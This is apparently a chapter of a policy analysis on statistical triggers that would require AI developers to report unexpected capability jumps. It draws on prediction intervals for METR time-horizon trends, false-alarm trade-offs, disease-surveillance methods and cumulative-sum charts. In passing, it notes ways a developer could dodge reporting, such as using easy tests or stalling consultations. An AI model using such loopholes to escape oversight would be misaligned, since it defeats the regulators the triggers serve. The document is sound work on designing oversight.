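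Suppose eight models came out three months apart. Their dates run from month 0 to month 21, so the average is 10.5 and Sxx is 378. A model released six months after the eighth is 16.5 months from the average, which makes the last term 16.5²/378, or 0.72. The square root of 1 + 0.125 + 0.72 is 1.36, and multiplying by 2.45 gives a half-width of 3.3s. For a model released twelve months after the eighth, the half-width is 3.8s.

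For time horizons, s might be about half a doubling. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so one doubling corresponds to roughly two standard deviations. This estimate covers only measurement error, and real differences between models would increase s. The table applies the half-doubling value to a made-up trend with a doubling time of four months.

| Time since the last model in the fit | Half-width | Ratio to the expected horizon at the upper limit | Months ahead of trend at the upper limit |
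|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.1s | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 3.3s | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 3.8s | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 24 months | 5.1s | 5.8 | 10.1 |

If METR measured a model at exactly six months ahead of trend, the result would be inside the interval in every row, so the developer would not have to report it. If the model's true lead were six months, measurement error would sometimes push the result over the limit, but the trigger would miss the jump more than half the time.

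Using sixteen models from almost four years lowers the limit six months ahead from 6.6 months to 4.9, but the oldest may belong to a slower trend. Even unlimited past data would lower it only to 3.9 months, because the new model's own error would remain. More precise measurements would help more, since halving s halves every limit. Epoch AI's index already has a narrower interval. For November 2026, it was about 3 points on either side of the line, or two and a half months of progress.

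### What the formula leaves out

These limits assume that a straight line is the right curve, that the analyst fitted it to the right years, and that the models' errors are independent.

The choice of curve matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a straight line through METR's data reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, while a quadratic reaches it in November 2027. That ten-month gap grows to more than two and a half years for a horizon of 125 years. The author thinks even the intervals around these dates are too narrow, because the calculation treats the human working times as exactly known.

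The choice of which years to fit has a large effect much sooner. METR's trend lines for models since 2023 and since 2024 diverge by about two thirds of a doubling within six months, which is more than two and a half months of progress on the four-month trend. Depending on the same choice, Claude Mythos Preview was anywhere from 14 months ahead of trend to almost two months behind.

Errors that mainly affect the strongest models distort a residual more than errors that affect all models equally, which largely cancel out. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered them by 10 to 15%. Older models' horizons generally changed less. A 35% cut equals 0.6 doublings, or two and a half months of progress, and most of it would be subtracted from the newest model's residual. METR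 considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

Drafters could measure how wrong the agreed method has been instead of estimating each omission separately. In this backtest, they would fit the curve to the models available at some past date, forecast the next six months, record the error, and repeat this for later dates. Those errors would include the effects of a wrong curve or a badly chosen window. But two years of data contain only four separate six-month periods, and the first fit needs some of them. A backtest this short could show that the formula's interval is much too narrow, but it could not establish a limit that only one model in a hundred should exceed.

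### Many tests a year

A trigger reacts only to results above the line, so its drafters could use a one-sided test and put the whole 5% chance of a false alarm on that side. In the example, this lowers the limit six months ahead from 6.6 months to 5.3. But they would apply the test many times, about seven a year if we go by Epoch AI's list of 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%.

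Governments would probably want to track several capabilities. With ten independent measures there are 70 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%. To reduce that to 5%, drafters would have to cut each test's false-alarm chance to 0.07%. If they know the line and the scatter exactly, the limit must be about 3.2 standard deviations. With eight past models, the multiplier t rises to about 5.5, because a scatter estimated from so few models could be far too small.

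| False-alarm target | Limit with eight past models | Limit with unlimited past data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per model, one measure (30% a year) | 5.3 months ahead | 3.3 months ahead |
| 5% a year, one measure | 9.2 months ahead | 4.9 months ahead |
| 5% a year, ten independent measures | 15 months ahead | 6.4 months ahead |

A model 15 months ahead of the trend would have a horizon almost 14 times the expected one. Such an extreme limit also relies heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed even in the far tail, and nobody can check that with eight models.

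Real measures are correlated, because the same model takes all the tests and many benchmarks require similar skills. This makes false alarms less likely. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the ten residuals, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall from 97% to about 86%. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be about 69%, and it would return to 30% only if all ten always moved together. If the line and scatter are known, the limit for a 5% yearly chance is therefore between 2.4 and 3.2 standard deviations. But agreement between correlated measures also confirms a jump less strongly. Witkin's objection in Transformer, that other time-horizon benchmarks share METR's sources of error, matters for this reason.

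Tests of successive models aren't independent, because they use the same baseline. If the fitted line is too low, every new model looks more surprising than it should, and false alarms come in clusters. Three reports in one year would then be weaker evidence than three independent reports.

*An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, when monitoring many places at once. A government could, for example, accept one false report in five. This would suit an agency that receives dozens of reports a year, but with only one or two a year, checking whether the trigger met the target would take many years.

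### Weighing false alarms against missed jumps

There is nothing special about 5%. The right limit depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability, given the measurement, that a real jump has occurred. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of staying silent is p × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of missing a real jump. Reporting is cheaper when

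p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed jump costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a developer should report whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

This 5% differs from the 5% of a significance test, which is the chance of a result this high if there was no jump. Applying the rule requires the chance that there was a jump given the result, which also depends on how common jumps are. The next table is only an illustration. It assumes that every real jump is worth six months of progress, that the forecast reaches six months beyond the same eight models, and that s is known to be half a doubling.

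| Share of new records with a real jump | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a missed jump | Report at | Chance of a false alarm in a year without jumps | Real jumps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 20 | 2.0 months ahead | 84% | 93% |
| 10% | 1 to 1 | 5.7 months ahead | 12% | 54% |
| 1% | 1 to 20 | 5.0 months ahead | 21% | 65% |
| 1% | 1 to 1 | 8.7 months ahead | 0.5% | 16% |

If jumps are fairly common and false alarms do little harm, developers should report a lead of only two months and accept a false alarm in most years. If jumps are rare and a false alarm is as bad as a missed jump, the best rule misses most six-month jumps. Nobody knows how common jumps are. Grace's history of technology contains large jumps in 1.4% of new data points, but those jumps were equivalent to at least a century of progress.

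The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. A confidential call to a regulator might take a few days of staff time, while a formal message to a rival government could affect markets or prompt a military response. False alarms probably also do more harm as they accumulate. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* warns that frequent false alarms make the public distrust a surveillance system. Officials who receive repeated false reports may also stop reading new ones carefully.

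### What disease surveillance tolerates

Epidemiologists have set limits of this kind for decades. Since the early 1990s, health authorities in England and Wales have scanned laboratory reports with a method by Farrington and colleagues. Each week, the method uses the previous five years of data to estimate the expected number of cases of each disease, allowing for seasons and any trend. It flags a disease if the actual number is above an upper limit, which is usually set to give a nominal false-alarm chance of 0.5%.

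*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) tested the original method and two revisions on data built from twenty years of English and Welsh records. It separated each disease's outbreaks from its background level, moved them forward a year, and added them back, so it was known when the outbreaks occurred. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) ran 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series.

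| Method | Tested by | False alarms per outbreak-free week | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Farrington | Enki and colleagues | 1.63% | 57% |
| Revision with a negative binomial limit | Enki and colleagues | 0.76% | 51% |
| Revision with a normal approximation | Enki and colleagues | 0.87% | 53% |
| Original Farrington | Bédubourg and Le Strat | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| Improved Farrington | Bédubourg and Le Strat | 1.0% | 43.3% |

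In Enki and colleagues' test, the original method estimated each baseline from about 35 weekly counts and produced false alarms at three to almost five times its nominal rate. The revisions used about 260 counts and still produced false alarms at one and a half to two times the nominal rate. A trigger fitted to eight AI models could exceed its nominal rate by more, so its drafters should treat a calculated false-alarm rate of 5% as optimistic.

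The revised methods raised fewer false alarms in ordinary weeks but missed more outbreaks. They did much better on long outbreaks, and all three versions that Enki and colleagues tested detected between 81% and 83% of those lasting at least seven weeks. The size of this trade-off depends on the method. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, one common algorithm detected 85.9% of small outbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, but only 10.9% at a rate of 0.8%. With a hidden Markov model, which estimates whether the disease is currently in an outbreak state, detection fell only from 100% to 93.8% over a similar range of false-alarm rates. Improving the model of normal variation can therefore help more than moving the limit.

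With 70 independent AI tests a year, the revised methods' false-alarm rates would give a 40 to 50% yearly chance of at least one false alarm. Health authorities can tolerate far more false alarms because a flag only starts a review. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* (Enki, Noufaily and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system gives epidemiologists a short list of diseases, ranked by how unusual the counts are. It argues that getting the ranking right may matter more than meeting a nominal error rate. If laboratories report 300 kinds of pathogen in a week, a 1% false-alarm rate adds about three names to the list.

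For a firmer alarm, the 2016 comparison suggests a threshold of 0.985 for the probability of an outbreak. Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a false alarm is about 66 times as bad as a missed outbreak. Such a high threshold is easier to defend when something else is likely to catch the outbreak, and the English system was designed as a backup to local and national investigators. A government that depends on a developer to report an unreleased model has no comparable backup, so it has good reason to set a much lower threshold.

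### Small leads that last

A limit for single models is poor at finding a small but lasting lead. If every new model is two months ahead of the old trend, few of them will exceed a limit of five or six months. Factories have the same problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, and engineers detect it with a cumulative-sum chart. For each new observation, they update a running total:

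New total = max(0, old total + y − k)

Here y is the residual divided by its standard deviation. The total rises when y is larger than k and otherwise falls back towards zero, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k to half the shift of interest gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

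The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a chart that has k = 0.5 and h = 5 to a rule that signals only when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. The table converts the chapter's averages to time by assuming seven models a year, and converts the shifts to months ahead of trend using the earlier values of half a doubling and four months.

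| Lasting lead | Average wait with the single limit | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 models, or 53 years | 465 models, or 66 years |
| 1 month | 155 models, or 22 years | 38 models, or 5.4 years |
| 2 months | 44 models, or 6.3 years | 10.4 models, or 18 months |
| 4 months | 6.3 models, or 11 months | 4.0 models, or 7 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 models, or 3 months | 2.6 models, or 4 months |

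The cumulative sum finds a two-month lead more than four times as fast as the single limit, but it still takes 18 months, which is a long time in AI development. A government could shorten the wait by accepting more than one false alarm in 66 years. If it watched only for upward shifts and lowered h to 2, it would get a false alarm about every five and a half years and find a two-month lead in seven or eight months on average, according to a standard approximation. The single limit finds a six-month lead slightly faster, so engineers often run both charts together.

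If the pace doubles, the residuals keep growing. Ignoring random error, the cumulative sum with h = 5 and the single limit would both signal at the fourth model, about seven months after the change. The cumulative sum, which is more complicated, therefore mainly helps with small, steady leads.

All these figures assume that the expected value and the scatter are known. When a trend is fitted to only a handful of models, the line may be slightly too low, which adds a small positive error to every residual, and the chart adds those errors up. Bédubourg and Le Strat found that four versions of this kind of chart gave false alarms in 40 to 44% of outbreak-free weeks when run with a software package's default settings, which were unsuitable for the trends and seasons in the data. A government should test its own chart on simulated AI trends before using it to require reports.

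### Frozen and refitted baselines

Drafters also have to decide whether to keep the trend line fixed or refit it after each new model. This choice can determine whether a lasting change is ever reported. Suppose the eight models from the first example lie exactly on a four-month doubling trend, and new models continue to appear every three months. The table shows how many months ahead of trend each new model would be if progress jumped once by six months, or if its pace doubled.

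| New model | One-off jump, frozen line | One-off jump, refitted line | Doubled pace, frozen line | Doubled pace, refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3.3 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 3rd | 6 | 1.6 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 4th | 6 | 0.4 | 12 | 6.1 |
| 5th | 6 | −0.4 | 15 | 6.4 |

If the pace of improvement doubled, a trigger set at seven months would fire at the third model, provided the trend line was frozen. If the line was refitted, the trigger would never fire and developers would never have to report a surprise, because the baseline would bend upwards almost as fast as the models improved.

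After a one-off jump, by contrast, every later model would set off a frozen line with a five-month trigger, although only the model that made the jump contained anything new. The frozen line also becomes less reliable with age. Two years after the last model used to fit it, the 95% limit has widened to ten months, and ordinary changes in spending or methods may have made the old trend irrelevant.

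The Farrington method refits its baseline every week but gives less weight to unusually high past counts, so that old outbreaks don't hide new ones. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, found that the original version reduced the weight of too many weeks. Its threshold was a standardized residual of 1, which many ordinary weeks exceed. This low threshold and a baseline built on too few weeks increased the number of false alarms. A much higher threshold reduced it.

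That solution transfers poorly to AI because capability gains, unlike outbreaks, usually last. After a real jump, every later model scores high by the old standard, so a line that keeps discounting high scores effectively stops updating. One compromise would be to freeze the line for a year, then fit a new one and keep the old one for comparison for another year. Developers would report a model that exceeded either line's limit. After a first report, they would report again only if the lead over the old line had grown by an agreed amount.

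### Results that are only lower bounds

Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was reported as at least 16 hours because METR's tasks could not measure more. A trigger needs a rule for such results. If the baseline is 4 hours and the limit is 3.2 times that, or about 13 hours, a result of at least 16 hours is above the limit, barring measurement error in the bound. If the baseline is 8 hours, the limit is about 26 hours, and the same result doesn't show whether the model has exceeded it. The developer should then have to arrange a harder test or treat the case as a possible jump, because if unresolved results counted as negative, a developer could avoid reporting by using an easy test.

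Lower bounds also distort a refitted line if the analyst enters them as exact values. If the ninth model's true horizon is 32 hours and the analyst records 16, the expected value for the next model falls by 0.44 doublings, and that model will look almost two months further ahead of trend than it should. Survival analysis, which statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this by recording only that the true value is above the bound. Kwa's note for METR mentions the same approach for human testers who give up on a task, since their failure suggests the task takes longer than the time they spent.

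### Consultation and formal notice

With the limits used in this chapter's examples, no single threshold catches most six-month jumps without frequent false alarms. Two thresholds with different consequences would ease the problem. The English surveillance system separates the automatic flag from the decision to investigate, and Ho and colleagues recommended the same separation for their breakpoint program.

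A trigger for AI could have two levels, though the numbers here are illustrative. At two months ahead of trend, the developer would have to consult an evaluator confidentially, hand over the test results, and allow further tests. At 5.7 months, the government would send a formal notice. The cost rule gives these limits if 10% of records contain a real jump and a missed jump is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary consultation and just as bad as an unnecessary notice. About 93% of six-month jumps would lead to a consultation, and 54% would pass the higher limit on the first measurement.

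The evaluator could then use the consultation to reduce the uncertainty. Testing the new model on a second set of tasks with independent errors would lower the 95% limit in the original example only from 6.6 to about 5.7 months, because almost half of the forecast's variance comes from the fitted line. Running the earlier models on the new tasks would reduce that variance too. Asking how much compute the developer had used, or looking at unreleased models, would help the evaluator tell a one-off jump from a faster pace.

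Waiting for the next model is another way to confirm a result. The decision rules in *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* require several days in a row above the threshold before raising an alarm. Two independent tests in a row, each with a 5% false-alarm chance, would both give a false alarm only once in 400 times. In disease surveillance, waiting for a second result adds only a day, but the next record-setting AI model is on average seven or eight weeks away. It may also be a smaller model, as Claude Opus 4.7 probably was after Mythos Preview. Retesting the same model therefore makes more sense for AI than waiting for another.

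A low bar for consultation also has drawbacks. With a limit of two months and seven records a year, an evaluator should expect one or two unnecessary consultations a year on a single measure, and many more on ten measures. Consultation would then be close to routine testing of every leading model, which some governments may want anyway but which requires staff and access. Developers could also use a consultation to delay a notice. To limit this, a formal notice could go out after, say, two weeks unless the evaluator had found an ordinary explanation.

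For a channel between the United States and China, the lower level could stay within each country, and only formal notices would cross the border. That would keep most false alarms away from diplomats, who might read them as threats or boasts. It would also let either government hold an embarrassing case at the lower level indefinitely. National offices using Annex 2 often disagreed about the same event, which suggests that this could happen even without bad faith. The two governments could reduce the risk by sharing the number of consultations each year and the size of the largest residual, without naming the models or companies.
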